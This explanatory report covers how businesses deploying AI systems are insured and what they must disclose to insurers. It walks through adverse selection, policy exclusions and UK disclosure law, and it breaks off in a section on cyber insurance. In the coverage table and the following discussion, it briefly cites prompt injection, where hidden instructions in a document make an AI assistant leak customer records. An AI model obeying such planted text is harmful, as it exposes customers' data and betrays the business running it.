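# What AI deployers should have to disclose to their insurers

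## How AI risk is insured and what insurers cannot see

A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own operations or services. If the system causes harm, for example by misinforming a customer or approving defective parts on a production line, the deployer may have to pay for the damage. It can buy insurance against that cost. The insurer decides whether to offer cover, and at what price, based on what it can learn about the system, which the deployer runs but another company often built.

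### What an insurer sells

An insurer promises to pay for specified losses, up to a limit, in return for a premium. The policyholder usually bears the first part of each loss (the retention, or deductible). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI loss that businesses want to insure against. In a first-party loss, the system damages the policyholder's own data, operations or reputation. In a liability loss, it harms a customer, a business partner or a member of the public, who then sues. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, and the co-authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI developers.

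Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Suppose a deployer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected yearly loss is $20,000, and the premium has to cover that plus the insurer's expenses and a return on its capital. An underwriter who is uneasy about an applicant can raise the price, lower the coverage limit, require a safeguard, exclude one kind of loss or decline the application.

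A developer trains the model and sells access to it under a contract that leaves most of the risk with the deployer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Under such a cap, a deployer that spent $50,000 on the model over that period and faces a $1 million claim could recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The large developers do protect customers against some intellectual property claims. The deployer passes part of the remaining risk to an insurer, often through a broker, and the insurer passes part of that to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

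Less information is available at each step from developer to deployer to insurer to reinsurer. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the deployer knows which data and tools it has connected to the model. The insurer knows what the deployer told it, and the reinsurer mostly sees totals.

Pooling risk works only if losses strike policyholders at different times. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims at thousands of firms at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer that does not know which model each policyholder runs cannot add up its exposure to such an event.

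### What happens when the insurer cannot tell applicants apart

In a hypothetical market of 100 deployers, 50 run the 2% risk described above, with expected losses of $20,000 a year each. The other 50 have a 10% chance of the same $1 million loss, so their expected losses are $100,000 each. An insurer covering all 100 would expect to pay $6 million a year in claims. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to quote everyone the same price, which must be at least $60,000 to break even before expenses.

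A careful deployer will pay more than its expected cost of $20,000 for peace of mind, say $35,000, but not $60,000, so the fifty careful firms drop out. At $60,000 the insurer would now collect $3 million from the fifty riskier firms and pay out $5 million, so it raises the price to $100,000. The careful firms go without cover they would have bought at a price profitable to the insurer. Each valued the cover at $15,000 more than its expected cost, so the lost gains total $750,000 a year. In this process, called adverse selection, riskier applicants buy cover and safer ones drop out because the insurer cannot tell them apart.

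If the insurer could tell careful deployers from risky ones, it might charge the careful ones $30,000 and the risky ones $100,000, and all of them could get cover. Asking applicants which they are would not be enough, because a risky deployer would save $70,000 a year by claiming to be careful. The insurer needs facts it can check, or facts that would be costly for an applicant to misstate.

Insurers can also sort applicants to some extent without asking them anything, by offering a choice between a cheap policy with a large retention and an expensive one with a small retention. Firms that expect few losses will tend to choose the first. A careful firm then gets a fair price, but for less protection than it wanted.

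The example assumes that deployers know their own risk, but they may not. CSIS also assumes that the policyholder knows more than the insurer ever can. Yet in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Where neither side knows the risk, safer firms have no special reason to leave, but the insurer will still charge more to cover the uncertainty or refuse the business. A disclosure duty would then make applicants find out their risk, rather than just share what they already know.

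After selling a policy, an insurer faces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose that staff who review an AI system's decisions cost a deployer $30,000 a year and cut its expected losses from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured deployer would keep the reviewers because they save it $80,000 in expected losses. A fully insured deployer whose premium does not depend on the review can dismiss them and save $30,000, while the insurer's expected payments rise by $80,000. A retention, which leaves the deployer to pay part of a loss, restores some of the incentive to take care. A premium that depends on the safeguard also does this, provided the insurer can find out whether the safeguard is still running.

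Economists explained both problems in the 1970s, and CSIS interprets insurers' current withdrawal from AI risk as confirmation of the theory. The evidence doesn't establish this, because fear of accumulation and a shortage of loss data would lead insurers to withdraw even if every applicant were honest and equally careful.

### Policies that may already pay

A deployer may be covered for AI losses without having bought AI insurance. The table lists the main policies and, for each, a loss it might cover.

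| Policy | What it usually pays for | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Intrusions, data breaches and the cost of responding | Hidden instructions in a document make an AI assistant leak customer records |
| Professional liability, including technology errors and omissions | Claims of negligent services or faulty technology | A law firm files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented |
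| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A miscalibrated AI vision system passes a whole run of defective products |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders | Investors sue over exaggerated statements about the company's AI |
| Employment practices liability | Claims by staff and job applicants | A hiring tool discriminates against a group of applicants |
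| Crime | Theft and fraud | A synthetic video of an executive persuades an employee to transfer money |

Whether any of these policies pays for an AI loss depends on how its wording treats AI. Silent coverage is cover under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. Affirmative coverage expressly names AI losses, while an exclusion removes them from cover.

When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced, or the policyholder may discover after a loss that the insurer reads the contract differently. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hidden instructions that hijack a company's own language model. A cyber policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and lawyers can argue over whether text that the model read in the ordinary way counts as such access. Directors' policies,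 such as the one in the table, also generally exclude deliberate falsehoods on any subject.

Most of the exposure appears to fall under silent policies. Trout and colleagues say these policies carry the "vast majority" of the risk from AI agents, and CSIS gives their figure as more than 90%. AIUC has a commercial interest in that estimate, but insurers' recent behaviour fits it. They are rewriting their forms to remove cover they think they may have given away.

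### The market in late 2026

In the United States, the rewriting of policies began with the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard wording most general liability insurers build on. ISO published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three forms. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to insurance for products and completed work.

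The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Both this definition and the phrase "arising out of" are broad. If a building contractor uses AI to prepare a single cost estimate and does everything else without it, the insurer might still refuse a claim over the finished work, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers have gone beyond the ISO wording. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that this would let an insurer refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI played a part.

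Insurers generally file such forms with state regulators, who have seldom objected. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), a summary by Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents, gives a lower approval rate of just over 41%, with under 1% refused. Those figures come from Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurance filings, and cover forms filed between 1 January and 21 April. Filings still pending in April probably explain much of the gap. When regulators did refuse, their reasons included overly broad language and missing definitions of generative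 AI.

A newer count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. The records are of filings, so they do not support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. An insurer may file a form to keep the option open and then attach it to a few risky accounts or to none. More than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, but Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, notes that not all of them have put the exclusions into use. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Verisk's vice president for liability told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms, and no published count of affected policies has settled the matter since.

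Affirmative cover is growing from a small base. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a system's measured performance falls below a level agreed in advance with the customer. Armilla, an agency that writes policies backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. In September 2026, CSIS still put the market's highest limits at $25–50 million, while PYMNTS found standalone policies with limits as low as $2 million. For comparison, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in one fraud when criminals used deepfakes of its executives.

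On 2 December 2026, the cyber insurer Coalition instead added AI wording to its existing policies. The new terms cover, for example, a customer's lawsuit over an AI product whose performance deteriorated over time (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Phillips, who heads cyber portfolio underwriting at Coalition, argues that blanket exclusions let insurers contest claims in which human error was the main cause. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, likewise warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Both companies earn money when businesses buy cover, but the point about wording holds regardless of that interest.

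The most detailed map of which AI threats insurance covers is by Leung and colleagues, in a version dated June 2026. They compared 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that the security organisations OWASP and MITRE maintain, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that name AI, six older lines such as cyber and directors' liability, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using language models to help find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and, where doubt remained, chose the more cautious code.

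Leung and colleagues found no public position for 969 pairs (67.8%). They coded the other 461 as 52.7% affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. They treat the affirmative count as an upper bound because they measured what insurers publicly claim. If a product page named a peril such as hallucination (a confident false output), the coders counted it as affirmative cover without needing to see the contract. Every pair also has the same weight, so a specialist product with few customers counts as much as a form that half the market might adopt. Ordinary general liability insurance is not among the six older lines and is counted only through its exclusions. They code the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, although a court could read "arising out of" to exclude many more.

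A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reproduced by CSIS, gives nearly the opposite impression. It sets 14 categories of AI risk against eight main lines of corporate insurance and finds cover available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. The table concentrates on conventional policies, and some of its exclusions are unsurprising, since nobody expects a general liability policy to pay for patent infringement. Neither total is a good measure of how well a given deployer is protected, and the detail by peril is more useful. Leung and colleagues found eight products marketed as covering hallucination, none marketed as covering employees' unapproved use of AI tools, and none that addresses a failure at one model provider affecting many insurers' customers at once.

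### What the underwriter does not know

Insurers usually make up for what they cannot see in one applicant by studying past claims from thousands of others. Hardly any such claims exist for AI deployers. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Claims data will also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago concern systems that could do far less.

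Applicants are the main source of information about their AI use, but insurers have asked them for little. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting" (quoted by CSIS). Insurers often cannot tell which models a policyholder runs or for what purpose, how it governs them, or whether the controls it describes exist. Yet in a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately.

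This missing information already affects what insurers will sell. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement of October 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. CSIS attributes this pattern to what underwriters can verify. A company that controls its model can show where the training data came from and how it validated the results, while a company that rents one, as most deployers do, cannot inspect it.

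Big "I" reports that Insuraviews expects AI exclusions to split into two types. One would exclude all AI losses, and the other would restore cover for AI use that the policyholder has disclosed and an auditor could check. Under the second type, disclosure would determine whether a deployer has cover at all, as well as what it pays. The law already requires applicants to disclose some facts, but it was not written with AI systems in mind. Which facts about an AI system, its safeguards and its record should an applicant have to disclose?

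## What insurance law already requires applicants to disclose

Insurance statutes do not mention AI, but they already require deployers to disclose some facts to their insurers. In the United Kingdom, a business applicant must volunteer every fact that would matter to a prudent insurer. In Germany and most US states, it mainly has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. A deployer that does not mention its AI because nobody asked might therefore lose cover in the United Kingdom but keep it in Germany.

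### Volunteering facts and answering questions

The duty to volunteer information goes back to *Carter v Boehm* (1766). George Carter, the governor of a British fort on Sumatra, insured against its capture by a European enemy. The French took the fort, and the insurer refused to pay because Carter had not revealed how weak it was. Lord Mansfield, the judge, reasoned that usually only the applicant knows the facts needed to calculate a risk, so an applicant who hides them misleads the insurer. He still decided for Carter, because the insurer in London could judge the chance of a French attack as well as Carter could and had not asked about the state of the fort.

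The Marine Insurance Act 1906 turned this principle into a stricter rule, which the courts also applied to other kinds of insurance. Applicants had to disclose every material circumstance, and if they failed to, even innocently, the insurer's only remedy was to undo the whole policy. Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, calls this a "brutal, simple vision" of disclosure and describes judges' unease with it. The Insurance Act 2015, in force since August 2016, replaced this rule for business policies with the duty of fair presentation. Applicants must still volunteer material facts, but the penalties for an honest failure are milder.

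In Germany, applicants must disclose the relevant circumstances that they know of and that the insurer has expressly asked about in text form, which includes email, according to *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*, by the law firm CMS. US states vary, but outside marine insurance, applicants generally don't have to disclose facts they weren't asked about, unless they conceal them in bad faith. California's insurance code is stricter on paper, requiring each party to communicate, in good faith, the material facts that it knows and the other cannot find out.

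Each approach has a weakness when the risk is new. A duty to volunteer information helps an insurer that does not yet know what to ask, but applicants have to guess what the insurer would want to know. They avoid that problem if they only have to answer questions, but then the insurer learns nothing unless it asks, and insurers have so far asked little about AI. Davey adds that both parties save money when the applicant presents the risk, because the insurer does not have to investigate everything from scratch. This argument is strong for AI deployers because outsiders can hardly inspect their systems.

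### Which facts are material

Suppose a British furniture retailer is renewing its general liability policy, and the insurer's form does not mention AI. The retailer's website has a chatbot that advises customers on assembling and fixing their purchases. In an internal test, the chatbot gave unsafe advice in 30 of 1,000 simulated conversations, for instance by telling a customer that a tall bookcase need not be attached to the wall. The supplier has since moved the chatbot to a newer version of the underlying model. The retailer has not told its insurer about the chatbot, the test results or the model change.

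Under the Insurance Act 2015, a circumstance is material if it "would influence the judgement of a prudent insurer" in deciding whether to take the risk, or on what terms. The prudent insurer is hypothetical, so the retailer's own view of what matters is irrelevant. The fact need not be decisive. In a review of the case law, Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) explains that it is enough if a prudent insurer would want to take the fact into account. Courts apply the test as of the date of the contract, without hindsight.

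The chatbot is probably material, because it gives the public unchecked safety advice, and a customer who follows bad advice could be hurt. A chatbot that only gave opening hours probably would not be. The safety chatbot may also fall under "special or unusual facts relating to the risk", which the Act gives as an example of a material circumstance. An insurer's failure to ask rarely excuses the applicant, though the retailer could still argue that few liability insurers ask about AI, so a prudent one must not care. The Act partly supports this argument, because another of its examples is anything that people in that line of insurance and business generally understand should be in a presentation, and no such understanding about AI exists yet.

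A July 2026 judgment involving Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, is the best guide to whether the failed test must be disclosed. Cometsambre had insured its liability for the ships it chartered. Between May 2020 and October 2021 its scrap caught fire five times, three times on board ships and twice on the quayside. None of the fires led to a claim, and Cometsambre did not mention them when it renewed the policy in 2022. That June another cargo burned, and the shipowner brought a large claim. CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy for failure to disclose pattern* reports that the court held the earlier fires to be material because they would have helped an underwriter assess the level of fire risk. Even the quayside fires counted, since it was "only fortuitous" that they had not started on board.

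By the same reasoning, an applicant might have to disclose a failed test. If the chatbot has 50,000 such conversations a year and the test was realistic, a 3% failure rate implies about 1,500 pieces of unsafe advice a year, and an underwriter would want to know that. The analogy is imperfect because the fires were real events, while a test can be made deliberately hard, and a failure that took an expert days to provoke is weaker evidence about ordinary use. No court has yet decided whether a business must disclose a failed AI test without being asked.

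It also matters whether the retailer fixed the problem. Davey discusses *The Nancy* (2013), in which a shipowner had not disclosed that port inspectors had found fire safety faults on the ship. The judge found that the insurer would have renewed on the same terms if it had known about both the faults and their repair. Likewise, if the retailer had corrected the chatbot and a second test had found one failure in 1,000, its insurer might have no grounds for complaint.

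A new model version is harder to classify. A new version number would not be material by itself, but the change becomes material if the new model behaves differently in ways that affect the risk, or if the retailer has never tested it. The retailer would be in a worse position if it had sent the insurer good test results for the old model without mentioning the switch. Factual statements in a presentation have to be "substantially correct", and a reader would naturally take the results to describe the chatbot now in use. For a forecast, such as a statement that the retailer expects few errors next year, the Act only requires the retailer to believe it in good faith.

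### What the applicant knows and has to find out

An applicant must disclose the material circumstances that it "knows or ought to know". A company is treated as knowing only what its senior management or the people responsible for its insurance know, including anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. For example, if a board hears rumours of poor test results and decides not to ask for them, it is treated as knowing the results.

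The Court of Appeal applied these rules in *Delos Shipholding v Allianz* (2025). The Indonesian authorities had detained a ship, and the insurers refused to pay because the sole director of the company that owned it faced serious criminal charges when the policy was renewed and had told nobody. The court held that he was not part of senior management, because he made no decisions and signed what the family controlling the business told him to sign. His knowledge of the charges therefore did not count as the company's. Simmons & Simmons worry that businesses could use such arrangements to keep awkward information from insurers.

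By the same logic, if the engineers who ran the retailer's chatbot test never told management, the company lacks actual knowledge of the result. But it "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. When Cometsambre denied that any relevant person had known about one of its fires, the court answered that a search would have turned up a fire at the company's own premises that the fire brigade had attended.

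A reasonable search by the retailer would at least include asking department heads where they use AI and asking the chatbot's team how it has performed. That should reveal the chatbot, even if the marketing department installed it without telling anyone, and any test report in the company's files. It might not reveal a failure that an employee had covered up. The official *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) cite older case law under which a search need not get an employee to admit negligence.

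The model version is a harder case, because another company holds the information. Under section 4(7) of the Act, the search covers information held within the applicant's organisation "or by any other person". The section gives the applicant's agent and other people insured under the same policy as examples. These are closer to the applicant than a supplier usually is, but the list is not exhaustive. The Explanatory Notes say that the search may extend to other persons where that would be reasonable and the information is available to the applicant, and that the phrase is intentionally flexible in scope.

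So the statute can cover information held by a model supplier, but only if the deployer can get it. Release notes on the supplier's website and an email announcing the new model are available to the retailer. A test report that the retailer's contract entitles it to request is probably available too. The supplier's unpublished safety tests are probably unavailable if the supplier would refuse to share them. For information that the supplier might share if asked, the outcome would depend on whether a reasonable retailer would have asked. No reported decision settles how the section applies to AI suppliers.

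What other businesses do will influence whether a reasonable search includes questioning suppliers. In *Delos*, the insurers argued that the shipping group should have asked the director whether he knew of anything affecting the risk. The court disagreed, partly because there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked their nominee directors such questions. If few deployers question their suppliers, a court may find that a reasonable search did not require it. Once standard questions to suppliers become common, a deployer that doesn't ask them will find it harder to defend a failure to disclose, even if the statute stays the same.

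*Delos* also left open what happens when a business asks the right question and gets a wrong answer, because the point made no difference to the case. The Act refers to what a search "should reasonably have" revealed. Read literally, this could mean that a retailer is taken to know about a change even if its supplier falsely assured it that nothing had changed. The court thought this might be unfair, and quoted the Law Commission's view that applicants should not be taken to know what others withheld through negligence or fraud.

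The Act does not attribute to a client information that its broker received in confidence from another client. If one client tells a broker in confidence that a widely used model has a dangerous fault, a second client that runs the same model is not treated as knowing about the fault when the broker arranges its cover. This protects clients from having to disclose secrets they never heard, but a warning relevant to many policyholders may go no further than the broker.

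### What the applicant may leave out

The presentation must be "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer, so an applicant cannot meet the duty just by sending everything it has. According to the Explanatory Notes, this rule is aimed mainly at "data dumps", meaning masses of undigested information, but an overly brief or cryptic presentation would also fail. If the retailer sent 10,000 pages of chatbot transcripts with the failed test somewhere among them, it would not have made a fair presentation.

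Insurers' own use of AI may change what counts as accessible. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?*, published in July 2026, suggests that courts might accept longer submissions once underwriters routinely use software to find the material facts in them. Finding those facts is certainly easier than when Parliament passed the Act. But it is still the applicant who knows which of its documents matter, and a test result is easier to find than to interpret for a particular chatbot.

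The Act also lets an applicant leave out some material circumstances if it tells the insurer enough to show that the insurer should ask more. The retailer might write: "Since May, an AI chatbot has advised customers on assembly without staff review, and we have test results on its accuracy." A prudent insurer would then ask for the results. A general remark that the company "uses digital tools" would not prompt that request. Cometsambre argued that its insurer knew scrap metal can burn and should have asked more. The court rejected this as an attempt to shift the burden of presentation to the insurer, which had no reason to suspect a sudden run of fires after about 12 years without one.

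Unless the insurer asks, applicants need not disclose facts that reduce the risk or facts that the insurer knows, ought to know or is presumed to know. An insurer ought to know what is readily available in its own records and what its staff should have passed on to the underwriter. It is presumed to know what is common knowledge and what an insurer selling that kind of policy to that kind of business would reasonably be expected to know. The retailer would not have to explain that chatbots sometimes invent facts, but it would have to disclose that its own chatbot gives unsafe advice in 3% of conversations, because general knowledge of chatbots does not include one company's record with them.

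It might be less clear that the applicant must disclose the chatbot's existence, since anyone who visits the website can see it. Browne Jacobson argue that if standard underwriting software searches public sources for risks, an insurer might eventually be presumed to know what the software would have found. The courts have not considered this argument, and even if they accepted it, a search of the website would not reveal the failed test or, in most cases, which model the chatbot runs on.

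An insurer can also waive disclosure by leading the applicant reasonably to believe that it does not want the information. Silence alone is seldom enough. The court found no waiver in Cometsambre's case, although the insurer had sent no questionnaire at renewal and the only form on file asked about claims, not fires. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) points out that the applicant's own broker had written that form, so it was not evidence of what the insurer wanted to know. The retailer therefore cannot rely on a renewal form that leaves out AI.

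### When the system changes during the policy

The duty of fair presentation applies before the contract is made and again at each renewal, which the law treats as a new contract. It also applies when the parties vary the policy, but only to changes in the risk that are relevant to the variation. An AI system can change many times in a year. If the supplier replaces the model four months into a one-year policy, the Act does not require the retailer to tell anyone until renewal.

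At renewal, the retailer has to look back over the year. Cometsambre had renewed on almost identical terms since 2010, and it did not have to report each fire as it happened. Its duty to disclose them arose in 2022, by which time they formed a pattern. The court asked what the underwriter would have done on hearing of all five fires together. Three model changes, each unimportant when it happened, could similarly add up to a system quite unlike the one the insurer agreed to cover.

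In Germany, a policyholder also has duties between renewals. Under section 23 of the Insurance Contract Act, it may not increase the risk without the insurer's consent, and must promptly report an increase that it notices later or that occurs without its involvement. The retailer would have to consider whether each new model made injuries more likely. Not every change of model increases the risk, but the retailer often could not tell without testing.

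British insurers can write a similar duty into the policy through increase-of-risk clauses, which require the policyholder to report changes. Some of these clauses end or suspend cover if it does not. Courts have tended to read them narrowly when the wording is general. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a clause about increased risk applied only where the change took the situation outside what the parties had agreed to insure. In *Ansari v New India Assurance* (2009), the clause instead referred to material changes in the facts stated in the application. The owner had stated that sprinklers protected the building, someone later turned them off, and the insurer did not have to pay for the fire that followed. A deployer that describes a safeguard in its application and later disables it would be in a similar position under such a clause.

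An insurer can also make the policyholder promise to behave in a certain way throughout the policy, which lawyers call a warranty. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Lonham v Scotbeef* describes a 2025 decision about a cold-storage company that had promised to trade on the terms it had declared to its insurer. It broke that promise with one customer, whose meat went mouldy. The breach was innocent, and the insurer would probably have had to pay at least part of the claim if the company had breached only its duty of fair presentation. But the Court of Appeal treated the clause as a warranty because it governed conduct during the policy, so the insurer paid nothing.

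The Act softens warranties somewhat. A breach suspends cover only until the policyholder remedies it. Under section 11, which applies to many terms meant to reduce particular losses, the insurer must also pay if the policyholder proves that its breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A retailer that promised staff review of its chatbot's safety advice, then stopped the reviews for a month, might still recover for a delivery accident in that month but could lose cover for an injury caused by the chatbot's advice. The retailer therefore has a strong reason to keep the reviewers, but overlooking a single change in its practices could be very expensive.

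### What a breach costs

An insurer has a remedy for a breach under the Act only if it can show that, had it received a fair presentation, it would have refused the policy or agreed only to different terms. This requirement, called inducement, depends on what the actual insurer would have done, unlike materiality, which concerns a hypothetical insurer. CMS's *Insurance Act 2015* describes a 2021 case in which the insurer succeeded partly because it could produce an internal practice note, written before the dispute, with instructions for its underwriters to decline such risks.

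Many insurers could not produce written evidence that an applicant's use of AI affects their underwriting. A liability insurer that prices policies only by turnover, trade and past claims will struggle to prove that knowing about a chatbot would have changed its decision. Davey recounts how a waste company, in *Niramax v Zurich* (2021), failed to disclose that an earlier insurer had imposed special terms. Zurich's pricing method ignored such terms, but Zurich argued that disclosure would have sent the file to a senior underwriter, who would have corrected an unrelated pricing mistake. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. An insurer that wants to enforce disclosure of AI facts therefore has to use those facts in its own decisions and keep a record of doing so.

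If the insurer proves inducement, its remedy depends on how blameworthy the applicant was and on what the insurer would have done. The table sets out the rules in Schedule 1 to the Insurance Act 2015.

| The applicant's breach | If the insurer would have refused the policy | If it would have agreed on other terms or at a higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | It may undo the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium | The same |
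| Careless | It may undo the policy and refuse all claims, but must return the premium | It may apply the other terms, reduce claims in proportion to the premium, or both |
| Innocent | As for a careless breach | As for a careless breach |

Reckless here means that the applicant did not care whether it was breaking the duty, which is worse than carelessness according to the Explanatory Notes. The insurer has to prove recklessness. A business applicant's breach gives the insurer a remedy even if the applicant was careful. Cometsambre's breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, but the underwriter testified that he would not have renewed at any price. Cometsambre got its premium back but had to meet the shipowner's claim without insurance.

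Suppose instead that the furniture retailer's insurer charged £50,000 and would have charged £80,000 if it had known about the failed test. The breach was careless. The insurer pays the fraction of each claim that the actual premium bears to the correct one:

£50,000 ÷ £80,000 = 62.5%

On a claim of £1,000,000 it pays £625,000, and the retailer has to find the other £375,000.

The rule is fair to the insurer, but it deters carelessness only weakly. If the retailer has an 8% chance of a £1 million loss, the fair price for full cover is £80,000 before the insurer's expenses, and £50,000 is the fair price for £625,000 of cover. A careless retailer therefore gets the cover it paid for if its breach is discovered, and full cover at a discount if it isn't. The threat of losing all cover applies mainly to deliberate and reckless applicants, and a company that never looked into its AI use will say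 it was merely careless.

The retailer can lose more if the insurer would have imposed different terms than if it would have charged a higher price. Suppose the insurer would have insisted that staff check all advice about wall fixings. The contract is then treated as if it had contained that condition, which the retailer did not meet because it did not know about it. The retailer might answer that it would have hired the staff if asked. In *Delos*, the trial judge accepted a similar argument and held that the insurers had no remedy because the owners would have replaced the accused director if the insurers had asked. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide the point but found the opposite view persuasive, because the Act changes the terms of the contract and not the facts. Davey would prefer courts to ask what the parties would actually have agreed. Until a court settles the matter, a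 deployer should expect to lose its claim if the insurer can show that it would have required a safeguard the deployer did not have.

US law is often harsher than British law once an applicant has given a wrong answer. The usual remedy for a material misrepresentation is rescission, which undoes the policy from its start. The insurer Travelers sought rescission against International Control Services over an answer in a cyber insurance application. California's code allows it even for unintentional concealment. If the retailer's figures were in dollars, a Californian insurer that proved its case could return the $50,000 premium and pay none of the $1 million claim, while a British insurer would have to pay $625,000. States differ on what the insurer must prove. In New York, it must show that it would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the truth, and some states also require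 proof of an intent to deceive.

So American applicants usually have to disclose less, but they may lose more if they misstate something. Full rescission gives applicants a strong reason to check their answers. It also gives an insurer facing a large claim a reason to search the application for mistakes, and Davey doubts that market forces alone would keep insurers from using technicalities to avoid expensive claims. Rescission can also leave injured customers without a source of compensation, unless the law protects them separately.

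### Why questions about "use of AI" go wrong

Where the duty to disclose depends on the insurer's questions, their wording determines what an applicant must disclose. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* quotes a form in which the US insurer Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue the applicant derives from "artificial intelligence software/services", and whether it uses "Generative AI in producing original content". The form doesn't meaningfully define either term.

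The furniture retailer could honestly answer 0% to the first question, because it sells furniture. A software company that sells an AI tool for sorting photographs would answer 100%, though its tool is much less likely to injure anyone. The second question might cover the chatbot, because the chatbot's answers are newly generated text. But the examples on the form are advertising and branding, so a manager could reasonably think the question was about marketing. Two retailers with the same chatbot could give opposite answers in good faith, and the underwriter would learn nothing from the difference.

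Law360 adds that such forms might not specify a period or whether they cover AI supplied by other companies. "Do you use AI?" could refer to today, the past year or the year ahead. It could also cover an email spam filter or a delivery contractor's route-planning software. Nearly every business would answer yes if it read the question that broadly, but an applicant that reads it narrowly and answers no may be accused of misrepresentation after a loss.

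In English law, the insurer usually loses a dispute over what its question meant, because an answer is not a misrepresentation if it is true on a reasonable reading of the question. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva* (2025), the insurer Zurich had asked on a form whether "you or any partners, directors or family members involved in the business" had ever been insolvent. A dental company answered no. After a fire, Zurich objected that two former partners in the firm that once ran the practice had gone into liquidation. David Quest, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, held that the question covered only the company and its current directors, so the answer was true. He would have resolved any ambiguity in the company's favour.

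Quest also held that by asking about certain people's insolvencies, Zurich had waived disclosure of everyone else's. A badly drafted question about AI could therefore leave a British insurer worse off than no question. If the insurer asks only about generative AI, an applicant may reasonably conclude that it does not want to hear about the predictive model the applicant uses to screen job candidates. If the insurer asks only about AI the applicant has built itself, the applicant could draw the same conclusion about a rented chatbot. A general warning to disclose all material facts may not prevent the waiver, since Zurich's form contained one.

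Law360 advises applicants to agree on a definition of AI with the insurer and attach it to the application, to date their answers, and to state what they asked their suppliers and what they could not find out. This protects a careful applicant, but if every applicant uses a different definition, the insurer cannot compare the answers or add up its exposure to a single model. The insurer would learn more by asking about specific functions, such as whether any software gives customers safety advice that no employee has checked. An applicant could answer that yes or no, and a court could later tell whether the answer was true.

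## What went wrong with disclosure in cyber insurance

Insurers have covered data breaches and other computer attacks since the late 1990s. They asked businesses about this technical risk, which outsiders cannot see, mainly through questionnaires, usually once a year. The answers often revealed little about how secure an applicant was, and under many policies they did not affect the price. They mattered most after an attack, when the insurer could compare them with what its investigators had found.

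### Long forms and yes-or-no answers

Some early insurers inspected applicants closely. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes an application that required a firm to attach its written security policy, intrusion test results and senior officers' résumés. The insurer then thoroughly examined the firm's networks and procedures. According to the paper, these checks addressed adverse selection by letting insurers tell risky applicants from safe ones.

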